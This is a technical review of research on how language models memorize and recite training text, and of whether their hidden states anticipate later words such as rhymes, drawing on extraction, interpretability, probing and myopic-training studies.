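Estimates of how much training text models memorize vary widely with the model and the test. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. Chen and colleagues found rates up to 100 times higher in some model families than in others. The rate for StarCoder, which was trained on code, was close to 10%.

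Cooper and colleagues compared passages from books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with passages from newer books by the same writers. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of this text would almost never appear in an output, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. But *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* describes the extraction of an entire Harry Potter book from the same model.

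Longer outputs need a different kind of matching because small errors accumulate. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts only long stretches that are nearly identical to the book. This method misses some memorized text but avoids counting short matches that occur by chance.

The evidence on poems comes from older models. In *The Chatbot and the Canon*, D'Souza and Mimno (2023) asked several models for 240 poems by 60 poets. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, retrieved 72 when given the first line and the poet's name, but only 26 when given the first line alone. It was more likely to retrieve poems by poets in the *Norton Anthology of Poetry*. Google's PaLM continued the first line of Langston Hughes's "I, Too" with an invented poem, but recited the real one when the request named Hughes. So a model that writes something new after a famous first line may still have memorized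 the original.

### Screening a couplet

Planning studies need to apply these methods to much shorter text. The earlier couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that dawn would end the night", could be familiar in four ways, and each needs its own check.

Researchers can first test whether the model memorized the whole couplet. They search for both lines together and then for the second line alone, ignoring punctuation, capitals and line breaks and allowing a few changed words. They also calculate the probability that the model gives the second line after the first, and compare it with the probabilities for couplets written after the model's training. If the search finds nothing, the model is unlikely to be reciting the couplet as a unit. A probability similar to those for the newer couplets supports the same conclusion more weakly. Neither result shows whether the model memorized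 smaller pieces of the couplet.

For the last phrase, the useful measure is how often the rhyme word follows the words before it. If a corpus contains "end the" 100,000 times and "end the night" 400 times, "night" follows only 0.4% of the time, so it isn't the stock completion. The share would be much higher if the line had ended "in the middle of the night". A stock phrase can pass Maar and colleagues' regeneration test without any planning. A low share rules out a stock phrase as the explanation for the words searched, but a theme of darkness could still make "night" likely.

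To test whether the rhyme pair was memorized, the researcher needs a collection of verse with its line breaks intact, because the words between "fright" and "night" differ from poem to poem. The researcher counts how often nearby lines end on the two words. This pair is so common that the count would almost certainly be too high to rule out memorization. With a rarer pair, such as "fright" and "anthracite", it would be unlikely that the model had stored the pairing. The model could still be using general knowledge of which words rhyme, but it needs that knowledge to plan a rhyme anyway. The researcher normally controls only the first line, so to get a rare pair they have to select outputs that happen to use one or steer the model towards the rare word.

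The last check is for a memorized template. The researcher replaces some of the content words with gaps, as in "She felt a sudden ___ of ___, and hoped that ___ would ___ the ___", and searches for other verses that fit. If many do, the model may have memorized the template and filled in the gaps. If none do, the model is unlikely to have memorized a template of that kind. Almost any sentence fits a template with enough gaps, so the researcher should decide in advance how many words have to match.

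The four checks test only for recall, so a couplet that passes them all may still be improvised. Couplets that fail a check can still be useful for comparison. Researchers could rank couplets by how familiar their phrases and rhyme pairs are, then test whether interventions at the line break work as well on the least familiar ones. If the effect disappears there, stored wording becomes a more likely explanation.

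### Prompts written by another model

Hanna and Ameisen had a model write the opening lines, which is a reasonable way to avoid famous poems, although that model may itself repeat memorized verse. The larger problem is that the prompt contains only the first line, and the model under test writes the second. A newly written line ending in "fright" can still lead it to the familiar rhyme "night" and a stock phrase that ends in that word.

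Model-written prompts could even make this worse, because language models tend to produce probable words and may end lines on common rhyme words more often than human poets do. A corpus search could test this. Whatever the result, researchers need to screen the finished couplets as well as the prompts.

### When the training data are secret

Companies often keep their training data secret, so outside researchers can't search it directly. They can search a public web corpus instead. If a couplet appears on many websites, the model has probably seen it, but the model may also have seen couplets that are missing from the corpus.

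Matched comparisons need only a training cutoff date and access to the model's probabilities. The controls still need checking, because new books quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a newer book, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and had to remove the newer book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

If a company doesn't provide a model's probabilities, researchers can sample repeatedly. By Hayes and colleagues' formula, if 100 attempts never produce a text, the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 3%, because at 3% all 100 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate applies only to the prompt used, so researchers should also try prompts that name the poem or the poet. A refusal is not evidence either way. D'Souza and Mimno found that ChatGPT sometimes cited copyright when declining to give a poem it had given before.

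If a model's training data is secret, researchers can also repeat the experiment on a model with public training data, such as OLMo or Pythia. This can show that the second model can plan without stored wording, but it can't establish where the first model's answers come from. If researchers can change the first model's hidden states, they can still try swapping in an arbitrary target word such as "spoon", which doesn't require access to the training data.

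## What happens inside a model when it recites

A model that has memorized "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" could produce the second line in at least two ways. At the line break, its hidden states may already hold the whole line, including the final "are". Or they may hold only enough to identify the nursery rhyme, so that the model has to work out each word when it gets there. Recall would be easy to mistake for planning only in the first case, where the final word is present before the line begins.

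### Finishing an idiom

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to observe recall as it happens. The researchers needed phrases whose last word a model could get right only by remembering it. Idioms suit this well, because someone who didn't know the phrase "cry over spilt milk" could end it with many other liquids. The researchers left out short idioms and those with a guessable ending, such as "it's raining cats and dogs", which left 814. GPT-2 large completed 392 of these correctly, and the researchers counted those as memorized.

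They then used a version of the logit lens to follow the last word through the layers. In the lower layers, the word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top of the model's candidates, while its probability stayed close to zero. In the upper layers, its probability climbed steeply, ending above 0.6. These two stages were much less distinct for idioms that the model got wrong and for ordinary text from Wikipedia, where the final probability was about 0.2. Interventions on GPT-2 medium were consistent with these stages: zeroing most of an MLP's output often changed the remembered word when the MLP was in a lower layer, but rarely when it was in an upper one.

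The two stages may be a sign of certainty rather than recall. The idioms counted as memorized were the ones the model completed correctly, and each has only one correct ending. Chen and colleagues later examined 20 models from six families and found a late jump in probability for unmemorized text as well. Memorized tokens reached higher probabilities, but a very predictable word in unmemorized text might too.

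The idiom study also looked only at the hidden state just before the last word, so it can't show whether the model already represented "milk" at "crying". A model may not need recall to understand an idiom. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that models understood memorized idioms better, but that some also did well on Chinese idioms they hadn't memorized.

### Teaching a model a passage

To study longer recitations, Huang, Yang and Potts trained pairs of models for *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that they inserted new passages at regular intervals into the data for one copy, the treatment model. The other copy was the control. They used 100 passages of 256 tokens each, all from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, and a second set with the tokens shuffled.

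Models needed repetition to memorize a passage. After a single exposure, a model with 6.9 billion weights could recite at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one. Models with more training memorized longer stretches, and they usually memorized natural text better than shuffled text. This suggests that memorization relies partly on general knowledge of language.

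The researchers then tested which recited tokens depended on the trigger, the words that set off the recitation. They had a model with 160 million weights recite a passage up to some token. Before it wrote the next one, they replaced the hidden state of one trigger token, at one layer, with a hidden state from random text. If the model then wrote a different token, the recited token depended on the trigger. Fewer tokens depended on the trigger as the recitation went on. The others often depended on nearby grammar, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The pattern was similar in the model with 6.9 billion weights.

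This experiment may understate how much the trigger matters. Huang and colleagues changed one hidden state at a time, so a token would seem independent of the trigger if two trigger tokens carried the same information. They also left the words recited so far in place, so a token that seems independent is one the model can work out from those words.

Dependence on the trigger also doesn't mean that the later word was present there. The model may look back at the trigger when it produces the word. The trigger would then work like a page number in a songbook, which the singer needs for every line but which contains none of the words.

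A second experiment helps distinguish these possibilities. The researchers copied hidden states at the trigger from the treatment model into the control model. If those states contained the coming words, the control model might write them, but if they only pointed to a passage stored in the treatment model's weights, the control model would not have that passage to retrieve. Hidden states from the last layer made the control model write the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were compatible. Some transplants produced two memorized tokens, but almost none produced four.

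This is the best evidence here that a trigger doesn't contain the recitation ready-made. It isn't conclusive, because the treatment model may hold later words in a form that only its own weights can use.

Part of a recitation needs no memory of the passage. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens without help, and the researchers left these out of the transplants. For the rest, they tested whether the control model's own components could produce the memorized token when given the treatment model's input. In most layers, they did so in more than half of the cases where a transplant had succeeded. In a few low layers the share was only about 30%, so those layers probably store some of what the treatment model learned from the passages.

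Many different prompts can set off the same recitation. Huang and colleagues used existing methods to try to remove memorized text from GPT-Neo 125M, another small model with public training data. With the original prompts, two of the methods left 22% of the passages fully recoverable. When the researchers also tried prompts that started or ended at different points, or that had a word replaced by a similar one, the figure rose to 56%. So changing a word or two in a famous line may not stop a model from recalling it.

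### Where a model leaves the memorized text

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the point where a model switches between reciting and writing something new. They started with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M could continue perfectly for 50 tokens, then shortened each prompt until the continuation no longer resembled the original. One prompt ended with the statement that a man named Marek is a Polish weightlifter. The memorized text had a full stop there, but the model gave "who" a higher probability. With the full stop added, the model continued with the memorized "He".

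The researchers built two datasets from such points.

- Continuing a recitation: each pair has the same opening, followed either by the memorized token or by the one the model prefers. In Marek's case these are "weightlifter." and "weightlifter who".
- Starting a recitation: each pair has an opening at which the model is about to leave the memorized text, and a similar opening from an unmemorized text. The model naturally continues the unmemorized one with the token that the memorized passage needs, such as a full stop.

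For each dataset, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that accounts for most of the difference between the members of each pair. To find one, they replaced the signals on some connections with those from the other member. The circuit for starting had 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, and the smallest circuit for continuing had 14.

They then tried each circuit on the other task. Disrupting the starting circuit while the model was continuing a recitation cut the share of memorized next tokens from 97% to about 13%, as much as disrupting everything did. The 14-connection circuit for continuing had only 41% of the full effect on starting, and the best circuit for continuing had 73%.

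A likely reason is that starting a recitation is harder than continuing it. To start, the model has to recognize the passage and choose the memorized token over one it would otherwise prefer. Once that token is in the text, it makes the rest of the passage more likely, so the text written so far may be part of what keeps the recitation going. A circuit that recognizes the passage can keep working at every later token, but a circuit that relies on seeing the memorized token can help only after the recitation has begun.

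Lasy and colleagues doubted that 14 connections could be the whole mechanism. The circuits mostly stopped working when the researchers disrupted them in other ways, such as setting their signals to zero, so the results depend heavily on how the pairs were built. The study covers one very small model, and many of its examples are short, templated biographies of athletes. It also measures only the next token, so it can't show whether the model already represented any later words.

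### Removing the weights used for recitation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire separated the weights a model uses for many texts from those it uses for only a few.

Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. For a single memorized text, a small change in the right direction can ruin the recitation, so the curvature there is high. But each memorized text has its own sensitive directions, so these become nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many texts, while directions that most texts use stay curved. The researchers therefore expected that deleting the flattest directions would stop recitation.

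Let W be one of the weight matrices in an MLP, a its input, and g the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in W's output. The researchers average over many texts to get

A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ].

If A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, and G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

The curvature of each piece is roughly λᵢμⱼ. It is high when the piece often carries a strong signal across texts and the loss is sensitive to the piece's output. The researchers kept the most curved pieces, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

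This edit changed layers 23 to 25 of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B. Exact recitation of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and exact recitation of historical quotes fell to 16.1%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect on other tasks varied widely.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
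| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged the model's arithmetic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

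Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorized many sums or calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for few other texts, so reliance on flat directions isn't a sure sign of recall. Recall can also survive the edit. The model lost 78% of its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives, one of the rarer kinds of fact, but remained about as accurate on common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

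They didn't test rhyming, but the edit could be useful there. If a model could no longer recite nursery rhymes but still prepared the endings of new couplets at the line break, that would be good evidence that the preparation doesn't rely on the weights used for recitation. The new couplets should use uncommon rhymes, since a pair like "fright" and "night" might survive the edit for the same reason that common facts did. If the preparation disappeared as well, the result would be as hard to interpret as the one for arithmetic.

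### Early and late layers

Researchers disagree about which layers matter most for recitation. Haviv and colleagues point to the lower layers, as do Eichin and colleagues, who tracked memorization during the training of the Pythia models. By step 256 of Pythia-1B's training, less than 1% of the way through, the loss on passages the model would later recite had begun to differ from the loss on comparison passages. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was already correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages.

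Most of this learning took place in the lower layers. The researchers stopped the final model from reciting by setting a very small share of its weights to zero, mostly in the lower layers. This had only a modest effect on other text. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling one attention head was enough to stop the reciting.

But Merullo and colleagues stopped recitation by editing much higher layers. Dentan and colleagues report that Menta and colleagues (2025) also reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers, and suggest that the two sides studied different kinds of text.

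In Pythia 12B, attention in the lower layers was most distinctive for text that the model could largely guess from the prompt, such as repeated patterns. For recalled text, the distinctive attention was in the last layers and went to the few tokens just before the one being written. Dentan and colleagues also found that computer code, which tends to be guessable, made up 54% of the samples in an earlier study that favored the lower layers.

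This can't be the whole answer, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive sequences and still found that the lower layers mattered most. Dentan and colleagues worked from attention patterns and didn't disable any part of the model, so the patterns may accompany recall without causing it.

A simpler possibility is that recitation needs both the lower and upper layers of the model. Chen and colleagues added random noise to hidden states at the first layer and found that later layers partly repaired the damage, but less well for memorized text. They suggest that the lower layers assemble the remembered information and the upper layers turn it into a confident prediction. Damage at either stage could then stop a recitation, so finding a place where damage stops it doesn't show that the text is stored there.

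Exact recitation is also easy to disrupt, because every token must be right. If an edit to the model left each token with a 95% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the model would recite a 48-token passage correctly only about 9% of the time (0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.09). An edit to the upper layers could therefore prevent most exact recitation while barely affecting a single strongly predicted word, such as the last word of an idiom.

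Chen and colleagues found that the attention heads most important for recitation were spread across the layers in similar ways within a model family, but differently across families. Activity in certain layers is therefore not enough to show that a model is recalling a couplet.

Other proposed signatures concern facts rather than wording. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that, in four models, separated factual questions from questions that need reasoning. The direction is the average hidden state for the reasoning questions minus the average for the factual ones. But a question such as "What is the capital city of the USA?" tests knowledge that a model could express in many ways, so the direction may not identify recited text.

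*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) assigns factual recall to early and middle layers and reasoning to later ones. The study used only 60 prompts, and its cross-validated results fit this division poorly, with layers 1 and 2 of the 28-layer model assigned to reasoning and layer 25 to recall.

### Whether the later words are there early

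On this evidence, a model reciting a long passage probably rebuilds it as it goes. Its hidden states seem to identify the passage and perhaps the next word or two, and the words already written help supply the rest. If the nursery rhyme works the same way, the hidden state at the line break could lead to "How" without yet containing "are", and the recitation wouldn't count as planning under Nainani and colleagues' criteria.

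But the passages Huang and colleagues inserted were ordinary prose, which their models were trained on a limited number of times. A model may have been trained on a nursery rhyme thousands of times and could have learned to retrieve a short line as a unit, though none of these studies tested whether this happens.

A probe might not show whether a reciting model has already computed a later word, because anything that identifies a fixed text also predicts every word in it. A probe trained on hidden states from "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" could learn that such states go with "are", even if the model hasn't yet computed "are". To avoid this, researchers would need to test the probe on memorized passages that were absent from its training data. Ma and Rui found that probes failed eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but they didn't report memorized passages separately, so any difference between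 the two could have gone unnoticed.

None of these studies gave the same model the same planning test on memorized and new text, and that comparison is the most useful experiment still missing. Researchers could choose memorized and new couplets with similar rhymes and line lengths, then patch the line breaks as Ma and Rui did. If the patch changed the endings and the words leading up to them only in the new couplets, then sensitivity to it would be evidence against recall of a whole line. If it changed both kinds of couplet, researchers would need a stricter test, such as swapping in "spoon".

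Gemma-3-27B uses the line break to control its rhymes, but its training data is not public. The OLMo and Pythia models have public training data, but researchers would first have to find one that uses the line break this way.

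## Reading later words out of hidden states

Probing studies test for anticipation in a much wider range of text than the recitation studies, including stories, answers and poems. The probes often predict well, but much of their success may come from cues that anyone reading the prompt could use.

### The token after next

Pal and colleagues ran their Future Lens experiments on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. They wanted to know whether a single hidden state contains enough information to predict the token after next. Moving the state into a generic request, as in the Madison Square Garden example, can fail just because the request doesn't suit it. They therefore used training to find a better prompt:

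1. Take the hidden state of one token, at one layer, while GPT-J reads a text.
2. Give GPT-J a separate prompt of ten artificial tokens. These are lists of numbers instead of words, so training can adjust them freely.
3. Replace the hidden state of the last artificial token, at the same layer, with the one from the text.
4. Add the actual next token, such as "New", and let GPT-J predict the one after it.
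5. Adjust the artificial tokens until this prediction is as close as possible to the one GPT-J made in the original text. GPT-J's own weights stay fixed.

With hidden states from the middle layers, this method predicted the token after next about 48% of the time. A bigram baseline, which uses only counts of adjacent token pairs, was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy was similar, at 44%, for names that span several tokens, so multi-token names don't explain the result. Accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence in the next token. It was 26% when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%.

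These results don't rule out recall. The test text came from the Pile, which GPT-J was trained on, and the researchers used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Both choices favor memorized and predictable text. In one of their examples, the hidden state at the end of "Marty McFly from" yields "Back to the Future", a film title that the model must have stored.

Long memorized passages probably account for only part of the 48%. If 10% of the test positions were in such passages, the highest estimate given earlier, and the method got all of them right, it would still have to get about 42% of the others right to average 48%. Selecting correct predictions could have doubled the memorized share to 20%, but the method would still have to get 35% of the others right. Short stock phrases are harder to rule out, because they are common in ordinary prose and a search for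 long memorized passages doesn't count them.

The method also makes it hard to tell where the later token was stored. GPT-J's own weights process the transplanted state, so the state might only identify a phrase while the weights supply the rest. Linear probes, which use neither those weights nor the actual next token, did much worse. When the last token read was a lowercase word with a space before it, the better probe scored 26.4% at layer 14, against 51.9% for the learned prompt. Pal and colleagues don't describe their results as planning.

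### Features of a whole response

Dong and colleagues do make that claim, about much longer stretches of text. Besides response length, story animals and multiple-choice answers, they predicted how many steps a model would take to solve a mathematics problem, whether it would answer a hard question correctly, and whether it would take the right side on a factual statement. Their probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, beat chance on all six. The probes also beat chance on prompts from a different dataset, so they hadn't just memorized their training prompts. Within a model family, probes worked better on larger models.

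But a reader can predict a lot about the response from the prompt alone. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to get a longer answer than a request for the capital of France. One of the multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the options include "populated areas" and "the desert". A reader can predict the model's answer before the model has written any of its explanation.

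A fair test would therefore compare the probe with a program that is given only the text of the prompt. In *LEAP*, Yan, Zhong and Li (2026) compared the two for response length while looking for ways to schedule requests efficiently. They scored each method by how well it ranked responses from short to long, with 1 as a perfect score. On a set of short instructions, a separate text encoder scored 0.82 to 0.88 across three models, and a linear probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.93 to 0.96. The gap was wider on real conversations, where the encoder scored 0.62 to 0.68 and the probe 0.78 to 0.90. These results suggest that much of the information about length is easy to get from the prompt. The probe's advantage might reflect a plan, but it might also arise because a large model extracts more information from the prompt than a small encoder does.

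Hidden states may add almost nothing to predictions of whether a model's answer will be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved on the best prediction from the prompt by about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise. One of the study's baselines used the question's category, a strong clue to its difficulty. The result makes sense, because correctness depends on the world as well as on what the model writes. A model could plan to answer "B" without representing whether "B" is right.

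Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, then a focus on local wording, then a final refinement. However, they had trained these probes on hidden states from the prompt, so the dip could mean that the model stores the same information differently once it is writing. The later rise could come from clues in the text written so far.

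In another test, Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers. Estimates from models without chat training barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. They conclude that models encode more of a plan than they can report. It is also possible that the probe found a correlation that the model doesn't use. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

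When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment, they swapped the hidden states at every layer at the end of the prompt, yet the animal stayed the same in more than 70% of cases. This is evidence that those hidden states mostly don't determine the animal. The model could still use the earlier words of the prompt, and it may have chosen the animal from them only when it was about to write it. Llama-3-8B, the only model both teams tested, responded more to the swap than the others did, so the swapped states could still have a weak effect in that model.

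### The topic of the next paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole paragraphs before Llama-3.2-3B wrote them. They took the hidden states at a paragraph break and turned them into text in two ways. The first method put the states into a prompt containing only a paragraph break and let the model continue writing. The second trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate program turned into text.

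They then measured how similar the recovered text was to the real paragraph.

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt alone | 0.20 |
| Hidden states in a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model given all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were therefore about as useful as seeing the first five tokens of the paragraph. They revealed the subject better than the details. The linear map produced text in a related field or closer 76% of the time, but matched the paragraph's supporting facts only 3% of the time. For the blank-prompt method, the figures were 43% and 15%.

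In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues looked for the point at which the next topic appears, using 20 pairs of topics such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. Text recovered from tokens before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break. They conclude that the model is fairly myopic and plans a paragraph just as it reaches that paragraph.

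The timing also fits breadcrumbs. A paragraph on Mayan architecture may well open with "The ancient Maya", so at the paragraph break the model needs the topic to predict the next words. The hidden states there can therefore encode the topic even if the model isn't preparing for the end of the paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to predict an outline of the whole document from the hidden states after the prompt. The outlines often had the right subject, but the prompts included a title and a list of topics, so the model could have taken the subject from there.

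Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text, and acknowledge two problems with this definition. A powerful enough probe may infer a plan that the model doesn't have, because the text so far is correlated with what comes next. If a probe finds nothing, the model may still have a plan in a form that the probe can't read.

### Rhymes at the line break

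Couplets are a better test because the model doesn't need to know the rhyme to predict the first word of the second line. Ma and Rui's probes did no better than word frequencies at predicting words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, but they predicted the rhyme words in new couplets far better from about the same distance.

This comparison is imperfect because the probes for ordinary text had to predict any kind of token, while rhyme words come from a smaller set in which words like "night" are common. A fairer frequency baseline for the couplets would count only the last words of lines.

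Ma and Rui's comparison between positions avoids this problem because the target is the same rhyme word at both positions. They trained one probe on hidden states at the line break and another on hidden states at the first token of the second line. In the largest models, the second probe did worse, even though its position is closer to the rhyme. It should have done better if information about the rhyme simply built up as the model approached it. The line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B to 38 in Gemma-3-27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the advantage was indistinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion weights but clearly present in the largest ones.

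In larger models, the hidden states at the line break carry distinctive information about the rhyme. The models are unlikely to be reciting whole couplets, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the first lines for the study. But the information may be only a copy of the rhyme sound, and only Gemma-3-27B used it in the patching experiments. Probes at the last word of the first line, which is the visible cue, also predicted the rhyme well. Ma and Rui add that regularities in their couplets may inflate the scores, and that their pronunciation dictionary misses some valid rhymes.

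### Comparing a probe with the text alone

The simplest control is to predict the later word from the visible text. For ordinary prose, researchers could use an n-gram baseline, which predicts a token from the few tokens before it. For couplets, they could use a table that lists the model's most frequent rhyme for each word that ends a first line. If the table predicts "night" after "fright" as often as the probe does, the probe may have detected only the word "fright".

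Stronger baselines make a better test of a probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 misleadingly worded queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a model needs to answer a query. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property that the wording obscured, compared with about 62% for a classifier based on short word sequences and another based on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). The probes had therefore picked up more than the surface cues those classifiers could use.

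There is a limit to what beating such a baseline can show. Let x be the prompt, h a hidden state computed from it, and y a feature of the response. If the model always picks its most probable token, x completely determines both h and y, so

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y) = H(y),

where I is the information that two things share and H(y) is the uncertainty about y before seeing the prompt. In other words, a hidden state can't contain any information about the response that the prompt lacks. When a probe beats a text baseline, it shows that the model has put some of that information into a form that is easier to read. The model may have done so to plan the response, but it may also have done so just to understand the prompt.

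### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Nothing in the language model could explain these labels, so the probe had to recognize each word and memorize its label. They define

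selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes did about equally well on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer could have done almost as well by memorizing.

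For couplets, a researcher could assign a random partner to each word that ends a first line, so that "fright" always goes with "spoon" and "star" with "ladder". The test couplets would have to reuse first-line endings from the training couplets, because the random partner of a new word can't be predicted. If the probe predicted "spoon" about as well as it predicts the real rhyme, it might just be detecting "fright" and outputting a partner it learned in training.

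But the two scores would not be strictly comparable, because a real poem might follow "fright" with "night", "light" or "sight", depending on its theme, while the control always uses "spoon". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a similar objection, that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorization.

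Even a very selective probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both groups.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use a measure that doesn't need a separate probe for each target. With it, they found that hidden states from before the model starts writing retained information about distant tokens when the task required it. In tasks governed by local grammar, the hidden states mostly held information about the next token. But hidden states could also share information with distant tokens when a model is reciting a nursery rhyme.

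### Splitting results by memorization

To find out how much recall contributes, researchers could score each test passage for memorization and report the probe's accuracy separately for high- and low-scoring passages. The Future Lens experiments would be a good place to start, because GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is public. Researchers could rerun them on Pile passages that GPT-J can recite, Pile passages that it can't, and text written after its training.

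The memorized passages and the new text would need to match in how confident GPT-J is about the next token. Accuracy depended strongly on confidence, so memorized passages could otherwise score higher just because they are easier to predict. Researchers would also need to check the new text for stock phrases.

If accuracy were much higher on memorized passages than on others at the same level of confidence, recall would explain part of the original result. If accuracy were equal, recall would be a poor explanation, but breadcrumbs would still be possible. Testing for breadcrumbs requires changing how a model is trained, as Wu and colleagues did when they blocked pre-caching.

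## Models trained on fully known data

Researchers who create a model's training data can make sure that a test item isn't in it, without searching a corpus or estimating how likely the model is to have seen a text. They can also change how the model learns, which helps to separate breadcrumbs from preparation for later tokens. But most of these models are small, and many of their tasks are nothing like writing a poem.

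### Blocking the signal from later tokens

The test that Wu and colleagues used to separate pre-caching (preparing information that only later tokens need) from breadcrumbs depends on where the training signal comes from. If θᵢ is the model's weights as it uses them at token i, and ℓⱼ is the loss at token j, the total signal is a sum over pairs of tokens:

Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

Only the terms with j > i reward pre-caching, and the researchers call training without them myopic. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states, so if it performs as well as a normal model, breadcrumbs are enough.

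Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task where preparation should pay off. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the correct output is xₙ. If it is on, the correct output is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

An efficient model with two layers would calculate sin(10xₙ) at every step and store it, although the output at step n never depends on it. When the switch came on, the model would only have to add up ten stored values. A model that hadn't stored these values would have to calculate ten sines at once in a single layer.

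Normally trained models did prepare. Probes could read only the current number's sine after the first layer, but they could also read the sines of earlier numbers after the second. Normal models had errors below 0.1 at every value of p, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1.26. The normal models prepared even when p was 0.01, although about 90% of the stored sines would never be needed (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

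This is clear evidence of pre-caching. The model can't be recalling the answers, because the inputs are random, and it isn't planning either, because it hasn't settled on any later output.

### Preparation in ordinary text

In natural text, blocking pre-caching reduced the GPT-2 design's performance only slightly, as described earlier. Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later tokens reduces a normal model's next-token accuracy. They trained a second model to predict only the next token, using earlier hidden states from the normal model. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the normal model, so preparation took up very little of the model's capacity. Preparation may still have occurred, because storing a rhyme at a line break might take almost no capacity.

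The evidence that pre-caching matters more in larger models is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 models from scratch, but they started the larger Pythia models from versions that had already had normal training. The myopic Pythia models therefore began with whatever preparation that training had produced. The wider gap between myopic and ordinary versions of the larger models may partly reflect how much the larger models had to relearn.

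Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for normal ones. They used different data, and they also stopped later losses from adjusting the weights that turn an earlier hidden state into something attention can use, which Wu and colleagues had allowed. That restriction may have made it harder for their myopic models to use earlier tokens at all. Probes could read parts of speech and other simple grammar about equally well in both kinds of model. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for information about how far into the story a passage came.

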